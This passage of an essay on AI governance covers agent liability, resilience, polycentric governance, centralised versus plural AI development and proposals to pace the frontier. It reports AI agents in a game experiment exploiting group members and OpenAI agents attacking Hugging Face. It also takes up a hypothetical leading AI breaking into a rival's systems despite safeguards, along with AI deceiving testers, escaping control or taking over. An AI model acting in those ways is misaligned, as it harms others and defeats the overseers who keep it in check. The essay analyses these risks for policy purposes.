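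Making each deployer liable for everything its agent arranged would be simpler. The wholesaler could then demand guarantees from the small firm and the other companies. But a company with £100 in the bank can't pay £10 million in damages, so the rule would need compulsory insurance or a deposit. Insurers would have reason to charge careless users more, although at first they would have few past losses to base their prices on.

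### Resilience or restricted access

Identity rules and thresholds leave out many systems already in use. In an October 2026 paper, RAND argues that governance has to extend to the millions of models and agents behind the frontier, including open-weight ones, because they spread faster than governments can track them. A system of ordinary intelligence becomes powerful when it is cheap to copy, runs quickly and has an enormous memory. For example, a mediocre fraudster who can hold 100,000 conversations at once may do more harm than a brilliant one who can hold ten.

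The RAND paper also claims that a distributed superintelligence already exists, since AI systems together can do things no single model can. A large company can also do things no single employee can, but few people would call it superintelligent. Still, the case for looking beyond frontier systems doesn't depend on whether AI systems as a group count as a superintelligence.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should put resilience, or preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, ahead of restricting access to AI. They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades and under human control. A request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so defences such as spam filters and secure browsers may work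 better than limits on the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on who can have powerful AI would become harder to enforce as costs fell. Restrictions would also leave more people dependent on a few companies, so a single failure could do more damage. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government barred people who weren't American citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems. The ban would keep the model from some attackers, but also from a foreign hospital that wanted to find the flaws in its own software.

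Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that people were already adopting AI faster than the essay allowed, and that AI could become far more capable than humans. If so, institutions might not have decades to adapt.

Resilience also depends on surviving the first failure. A bank can restore its records from a backup, but an epidemic that doubled every week could grow from one case to 67 million in six months, before most people had a vaccine. Restrictions make more sense for abilities that could cause this kind of harm, even if they only delay the danger. For ordinary fraud and most software flaws, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument, because many people already have access to the tools and defenders need them too. Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote an article with Kokotajlo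 and others who worked on *AI 2027*, in which both sides supported transparency, audits and incident reporting.

### An experiment with thirty agents

Many of these proposals divide authority among several independent bodies, an arrangement called polycentric governance. This should help people leave an authority that treats them badly. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested this idea with a mathematical model and with groups of AI agents.

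In their game, a group has a fixed cost of 1 each round, which its members share equally. One member, the "centre", makes the decisions. The others lose 0.6 a round by giving up control, so joining is worthwhile only if the group has at least three members. The centre can exploit any member by taking 0.4 from it each round, and members can leave only every five rounds.

Each member of a large group bears only a small share of the burden, but the centre has little reason to treat any one member well. The centre gains about 1.96 from exploiting a member for five rounds, allowing for a 1 per cent chance that the game ends after each round. If that member then permanently leaves a group of seven, the centre's larger share of the burden adds up to a loss of about 2.26, so exploitation leaves it worse off. In a group of eight, the loss is only about 1.70, so the centre gains overall from exploiting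 the member.

In general, the threat of leaving protects members of a group of size *m* if *m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδ^L*/(*d*(1 − *δ^L*)). Here *κ* is the group's cost, *d* the gain from exploiting one member, *L* the number of rounds before anyone can leave, *δ* the chance that the game continues after each round, and *α* the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves. With the experiment's values, the largest safe group has seven members, so thirty agents would need at least five centres. If members could leave only every 20 rounds, the largest safe group would shrink to three.

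The researchers ran the game ten times with 30 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Half the runs started with all 30 agents in one group and half with every agent independent. Each run lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Exploited members always left at the end of a period, though they often got a chance to rejoin later. Agents could see how large the groups were, but not whether a centre had exploited other agents.

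| | Started as one group | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven members | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Exploitation of members after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Share of the gains from grouping that went to centres | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres appeared in every run, but no arrangement lasted. Agents joined large groups to save money, centres exploited them, members left, and new groups formed. Centres took almost all the gains. Their share exceeded 100 per cent when the agents started as one group, because ordinary members then did slightly worse on average than if they had stayed independent. Having several authorities to choose from therefore did little to protect the members.

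Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that Luna's centres had faced. Sol began exploiting new members in 41.8 per cent of 1,988 cases, compared with Luna's 31.8 per cent. Where only Sol chose to exploit, it mostly explained that new members would replace those who left, while Luna focused on the harm of losing them. These explanations may not show what caused the choices. Even so, the threat of leaving is weaker when members can be replaced, just as a landlord with a long waiting list has little reason to fear losing one tenant.

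The results apply only partly to human institutions. People can warn each other, sue, vote or go on strike, whereas an exploited agent could only leave. But leaving was much easier for the agents than emigrating is for a citizen. The researchers used only five pairs of runs with one model, and they describe the game as deliberately simplified. However, they cite an experiment in which Chilean fishers often formed one large group when monitoring was cheap and many smaller groups when there was no monitoring.

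The mathematics is more useful than the percentages. It suggests that people who depend on an authority need to notice mistreatment, leave quickly and be hard to replace. A government could help a company's customers by making it easy to move their records and agents to a competitor, but it could do much less for people who depend on the only registry of agent identities.

### Who controls the enforcers

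To enforce shared rules, somebody has to keep the registry, trigger the circuit breakers and cancel identities. Whoever controlled those functions could shut out a competitor or silence a political opponent's agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might capture the enforcement system and disable it or use it as a weapon. It calls for ways to keep the overseers accountable but doesn't describe them in detail. Its proposal to limit large accumulations of computing power makes the problem harder, because a body able to restrain the most powerful company or group of agents would have to be very powerful itself.

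Capture can also happen without a takeover. CSIS finds that the strictest American bills failed, while those closer to what companies already did became law. This may partly reflect sensible compromise, but it also shows the companies' influence over the rules they have to follow. Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but it shows how few people know the subject well enough to write the rules, enforce them or work under them.

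Private auditors have a more direct conflict of interest. Illinois will forbid a developer and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. California will require its AI auditors to register from 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor there won't be able to assign anyone who was responsible for the same work at the audited company within the past year. But a developer in Illinois still chooses its auditor and can hire another one the next year. The threat of leaving then punishes strict auditors instead of protecting the public. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage investments.

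A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee charged to all developers. Developers could then no longer choose their own auditors, though the regulator would gain power. Governor Newsom's executive order of September 2026 also raises the possibility of placing independent inspectors inside AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. A kill switch could save lives if a system got out of control, but it would also be a valuable target for capture.

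Dividing that authority would reduce the danger. Suppose each of five bodies has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured. If one designated body could cancel an agent's identity alone, there would be a 10 per cent chance that a captured body held that power. If any three of the five had to agree, the chance that captured bodies could use it would be about 0.9 per cent. However, agreement takes time, and a fast cyberattack might be over before three bodies had met. Any one body could be allowed to order an hour's pause, with three needed to extend it. There would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one body was captured and could abuse the short pause, but an hour's pause would usually do far less harm than a permanent ban.

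These figures assume that the bodies are independent. Five agencies that answer to the same president might all fail together, and five that use the same AI model might approve the same mistake. The American state laws already have a mild form of this problem, since a model just below 10²⁶ operations falls outside all three. The EU's lower threshold would cover it, so adding one authority that makes different choices may protect more than adding two that copy the first.

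## Whether AI development should be centralised on purpose

Governments could merge the leading AI developers into a single project instead of regulating many separate ones. Whether they should is a separate question from whether one project would come to dominate without a merger. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, six researchers expect today's race to end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They think centralisation is likely and want to prevent it, so they recommend that dozens of companies share the frontier. Someone else might expect capability to stay spread among many companies and still favour a merger, because one project is easier to monitor than a hundred.

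### The case for one project

When companies are nearly level, one that stops for two months to study a worrying test result may fall behind its competitors. A merged project would have no domestic competitors. It could also move faster by pooling the companies' chips, which might leave more time for safety work later. Suppose American companies would reach superhuman AI in month 24 and China in month 30. The Americans could pause for up to six months without falling behind. If a merger got them there four months sooner, they could pause for up to ten.

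A merged project might also be easier to protect from spies. If three companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 27 per cent. A single project with the same level of protection would have a 10 per cent chance, and it could probably afford better protection and get help from government security agencies.

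If AI development were centralised, governments would have to enforce caution in only one place. If five companies promised to stop training when an AI deceived its testers, one that broke its promise could undo the caution of the rest.

Some people have called for the US government to launch an effort like the Manhattan Project. RAND vice president Jim Mitre says in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that this makes sense for anyone concerned only with keeping the American lead, but warns that it might also spur China to race. A moratorium could prevent an AI from escaping control in one country, but it could also let another country get ahead.

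### Hadshar and Davidson's case against a single Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine these arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could slow companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

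Merging American projects could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. In the example above, if China responded by merging its own projects and saved five months, the American lead would shrink to five months, less than if neither country had merged. A large project might also be bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

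Merging a country's AI projects could alarm other countries even if it didn't speed up development. In the RAND podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), the political scientist Karl Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger argue that it is dangerous to treat AI as a winner-takes-all race. Countries are reacting to what they expect AI to do, so they can easily misread one another. A single national project would be a very public sign that its government expected one winner.

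Hadshar and Davidson think a merged project would probably be harder to steal from, but that thieves would also try harder and might start earlier. With the numbers above, merging would make theft more likely if this extra effort raised the merged project's risk above 27 per cent. The protection would work better against criminals and small states than against China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest motive. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

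Their main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies employ people with the knowledge and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell good products to survive. A single project could keep its best systems for itself. It would also work more closely with the government, which would make the two less independent of each other. All this would make it easier for people inside the project to stage a coup.

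Careful design could help. The project might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, while the law stopped it from lobbying politicians or buying media companies. But a single project would sell access only because of a policy that somebody could change, whereas separate companies sell it because they need the money. Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a plan that comes close to explaining what would stop the project from ignoring such limits once it had become enormously powerful.

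Their best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They call this very uncertain and describe the work as a rough research note. They are more confident that nobody should feel sure a merger would be good.

The argument about power is stronger than the others because it doesn't depend on guessing how China would react. But its strength depends on how concentrated power would be without a merger. If the American government could already direct every leading company in an emergency, the companies would have less independence to lose by merging. A merger would still remove competitors who could notice a secret loyalty in another company's model.

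### How an international project could become a world government

Several countries could run an AI project together, so that no single government controlled it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government even if nobody planned it. If developers can make AI follow the rules they give it, somebody has to write those rules and decide what happens when they are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control a system that might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and claim the resources of space. Nobody could then force the board to hand power back to other governments, though it might choose to.

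Whether a centralised project becomes a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. The type of project also matters. A company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. An international project would be harder to restrain, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies.

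The Forethought note still says that the possibility of a world government makes an international project more desirable, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. An international project therefore offers the best protection against a dictator, but it is also the arrangement most likely to become a world government.

The note makes several other suggestions for such a project:

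- Democracies should govern it. Including every country would mean the United States giving up a great deal of power, which might lead it to proceed alone. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 per cent did.
- Its first constitution should expire after a set number of years, as the original agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did. The members could then write a better one with AI's help.
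- Each country should have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more. Otherwise a country could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.
- Countries outside the project should receive large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to steal the model or attack.

Fixed shares would become unfair over time. If two members began with equal populations and votes, and one's population then grew tenfold, each of its citizens would have a tenth as much say as a citizen of the other. The note acknowledges this problem. It also stresses that its views are weakly held and apply only to the extent that people take the risk of a world government seriously. It doesn't claim that an international project would be the best choice overall.

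The temporary constitution seems the least secure of these safeguards. The project would be far more powerful when the constitution expired than when the member countries signed it. A board that preferred the old terms could delay negotiating new ones, and the countries might no longer have the military strength to force it to negotiate. Splitting control of the computers among the countries from the start would protect them better, provided that no country could run the system alone.

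### The case for plural AI

Ramez Naam rejects the idea that safety requires one well-designed system in trusted hands in *Plural AI* (2026). Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers concentrated power the greatest danger. He thinks AI is more like the printing press or the internet than like nuclear weapons. In 1501, Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and that the authorities had to keep full control over the presses. Naam thinks the Pope was right to be afraid, mainly because printing threatened the Church's own power, which Martin Luther's printed arguments later broke.

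Naam doesn't believe that AI naturally becomes a monopoly, because users can easily switch between models. He considers several competing companies much safer than one, even if they all keep their models closed. He thinks open-weight models add further protection, since hospitals and small firms could use them to find weaknesses in their own systems. He also wants developers to check their AIs using other developers' AIs, but Kim and colleagues found that different models' errors overlap, which would limit how much these checks could catch.

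In a shorter essay, Naam puts the burden of proof on people who want a single system. He argues that we know from more than a century of history what concentrated power can do, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. This is a good reason to distrust anybody who asks for total control. But no earlier technology could pursue its own aims, so the absence of past disasters is weak evidence against the danger of runaway AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which is some evidence that the danger is real, though far from proof that an AI could kill everyone.

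Having many AI systems might also make cooperation easier. Countries and companies often turn to a central authority because finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements is expensive. AI agents could search for partners and bargain continuously, and might check one another's promises as Yudkowsky suggested. Software engineers can already make systems safer without relying on one trusted part. For example, the operating-system core seL4 gives each component only the access it needs, so an attacker who takes over one component doesn't automatically control the rest.

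Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, supports open models with safeguards. Meta has a commercial interest in this position. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it would lose less than OpenAI or Anthropic if good models became almost free, and cheaper models would weaken its competitors. This interest is a reason to give his endorsement little weight as evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

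The usual reply is that wide access also arms attackers. One of Naam's readers asked him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Naam expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders install fixes, though he thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run. He adds that many current attackers use closed commercial models after getting around their safeguards, so closing models doesn't keep them out of criminals' hands. But the developer of a closed model can cancel an account or improve the safeguards, which nobody can do to a copy on a criminal's own computer.

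Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This is a fair test, but the answer might come too late. If researchers discovered such a risk a year after a company published a model's weights, nobody could recall the copies. A government could reduce this problem by testing each model before publication and withholding only those that came close to posing that risk. Centralisation can be just as hard to undo, so waiting for certainty is risky for both sides.

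### Slowing down together without merging

Companies might agree to be more careful while remaining separate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI's improvement without stopping it. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet.

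His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check training as well as finished models, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors can't legally make some agreements of this kind by themselves.
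3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's, and find ways to verify them.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. They can learn much more from today's models, so he believes that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

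Other company heads quickly supported him. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. If companies kept improving AI but stopped releasing it, the gap between their private models and everyone else's would grow, and embedded evaluators might be the only outsiders who knew how large it was.

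Critics objected to who proposed the plan as well as to the plan itself. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can benefit the leading company by giving competitors less chance to overtake it. This is a reason to have someone else set the limit on the pace of development, though it doesn't show that a limit is a bad idea.

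The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is doubtful for nearly the opposite reason. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will push competitors to match them, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's progress also pushes competitors to build superintelligence sooner, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the example would be less powerful.

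China is the hardest part of the plan. Amodei insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling it advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He is therefore asking China to accept limits while helping to keep it behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to protect an American monopoly. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins overall.

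Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities such a lead would be in, how large it would be and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter. Those are reasonable questions. Both countries can safely slow down if a small lead can't be turned into dominance, but if it can, each has good reason to distrust the other's promises to do so.

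Governments have since taken a few steps. The Associated Press describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between Trump and six technology companies that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Axios reports that the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

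That month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. At the end of 2026, his speed limits are still a proposal. The accord and the incident channel might help companies and governments handle an accident, but neither limits how fast anyone may build a more capable system.

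### Proposals for international inspectors

A speed limit would require a way to check that countries obey it. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies can't do this alone if the dangers are as great as Amodei says. It calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major advance, with a leading role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks. A body with support beyond any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

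*AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a more demanding agreement in 2029. All AI research becomes public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Each country could also destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't expect governments to adopt it.

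Some AI resources would be much easier to control than others. *Pacing the Frontier, a Framework & Research Agenda*, which Clark summarises in *Import AI 473*, separates resources that only one user can have at a time from those that many can share. Chips and researchers' time belong to the first group, so inspectors could count chips or governments could tax them. Trained models and algorithms belong to the second. An inspector who confirmed that a data centre holds 100,000 chips might still miss a model copied onto a portable disk.

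The same paper lists several drawbacks of slowing down. It would delay medical and scientific advances, and it might concentrate power further. If computing became cheaper during a pause, developers could resume with much more of it, so progress might suddenly speed up. The rules could also remain in force after they were no longer needed. In a complete halt, the United States would also give up its lead, and inspections might reveal military or commercial secrets. These drawbacks are easier to justify if the agreement says in advance what would end the slowdown and who would decide.

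### How safeguards can protect dangerous rivals

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has pointed out that safeguards preventing a leading AI from taking over the world can also prevent it from saving the world. Suppose a well-aligned leading AI learns that a careless company in another country will release a dangerous superintelligence next week. The AI could break into the company's computers and delete the system, but its developers have trained it never to attack other projects. Inspectors can switch it off if it tries, and the other country has threatened to retaliate. These same precautions would be valuable if the leading AI were itself dangerous.

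The choice depends on how far people trust the leader and how much they fear its rivals. Suppose a rival has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Without safeguards, a trustworthy leader would always prevent this, but an untrustworthy one would always cause a catastrophe of its own. If the safeguards stop both kinds of leader from acting, the risk stays at 20 per cent. Removing them would be worthwhile only if people were more than 80 per cent sure the leader was trustworthy. If the risk from rivals were 60 per cent, they would need to be more than 40 per cent sure.

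A leader in AI development has an incentive to exaggerate both its own virtue and the danger from others, and an AI might be sincerely wrong about either. A joint body could address this problem, with the authority to stop a dangerous project anywhere and no single country or company able to order it to act. But a body that could overrule every state, even on this one question, would itself be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The paradox means that a world without a dominant power still needs somebody able to stop a reckless builder, though it doesn't show that safeguards are a mistake.

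### Which strategy fits which assumption

The September 2026 RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* offers a test for choosing among these policies. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, summarises the report's five main uncertainties in his newsletter.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is very dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for faster development is stronger |
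| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using advanced AI becomes more attractive | Restrain or suppress it, or find other ways to protect people |
| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperative strategies become possible | Restraint needs coercion |
| Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Acting alone may make sense for a country that expects to keep its dominance | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
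| Can a country suppress other AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead while careful countries hold back |

The report compares seven strategies. In "dominance", the United States leads and suppresses others. In "co-development", it builds superintelligence jointly with a group that includes China. "Preparedness" depends on voluntary coordination and the ability to recover from accidents. "Moratorium" is a worldwide halt that countries can verify. Under "deterrence", the United States stops its own most advanced work and threatens or destroys foreign programmes. "Acceleration" relies on markets to produce safety along with useful products, and "continuity of society" means preparing protected settlements in case everything else fails.

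A single Western project fits best with dominance, so the case for it depends on a decisive advantage being possible. If it isn't, the United States would concentrate power at home without gaining control abroad. If such an advantage is possible, the project might work as intended, but the people controlling it would then be the ones everyone else had most reason to fear. A joint project with China depends much more on restraint and on the two countries' willingness to inspect each other. Naam's policy makes most sense if no AI could kill everyone by itself, but none of the five questions is directly about that.

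The choice also depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* finds that cooperative development may work well if advanced AI is more than 20 years away, because researchers would have time to understand alignment. If it is less than five years away and alignment is moderately difficult, the paper favours either a global moratorium or a push for strategic advantage. Those two policies are almost opposites, so knowing that time is short isn't enough to choose between them.

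RAND recommends keeping options open. Its *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), a video from December, argues that every strategy rests on unresolved assumptions and that committing too early or too late removes choices. The advice is sensible, but some options disappear while a government waits. A moratorium becomes harder to verify as chips spread and training becomes cheaper, so a government that wants to keep that option has to develop inspection methods now.

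Many measures would be useful whether or not one project pulled ahead, while others depend on which forecast is right.

| Measure | If one project pulls far ahead | If many stay nearly level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside frontier companies | Outsiders learn about unreleased models and secret loyalties | Several companies have less chance to cut corners |
| Repairing critical software and keeping offline backups | The leader's attack takes longer | Criminals and runaway agents do less damage |
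| An incident channel between governments | Rivals are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Countries can trace and stop a spreading failure sooner |
| Agreed rules on who commands the leading project | Nobody can easily use it to seize power | Little effect |
| Identities and insurance for AI agents | Little effect on a leader that controls the registry | Victims can find out who should pay |

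Resilience would also help under either forecast. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) recommends making resilience the central aim of public policy because experts disagree so strongly about AI's future. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and argues that an AI industry that could survive an attack would help deter one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of sabotage.

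Protecting AI models from theft keeps dangerous ones away from criminals whether or not a single superintelligence emerges, but it also helps the leading developer keep its advantage. Publishing model weights reduces that advantage but gives criminals access to the models. Governments could ease this trade-off by requiring strong protection for the newest models and letting older ones spread once defenders had time to prepare. That would work only while the older models remained useful against the newest ones.
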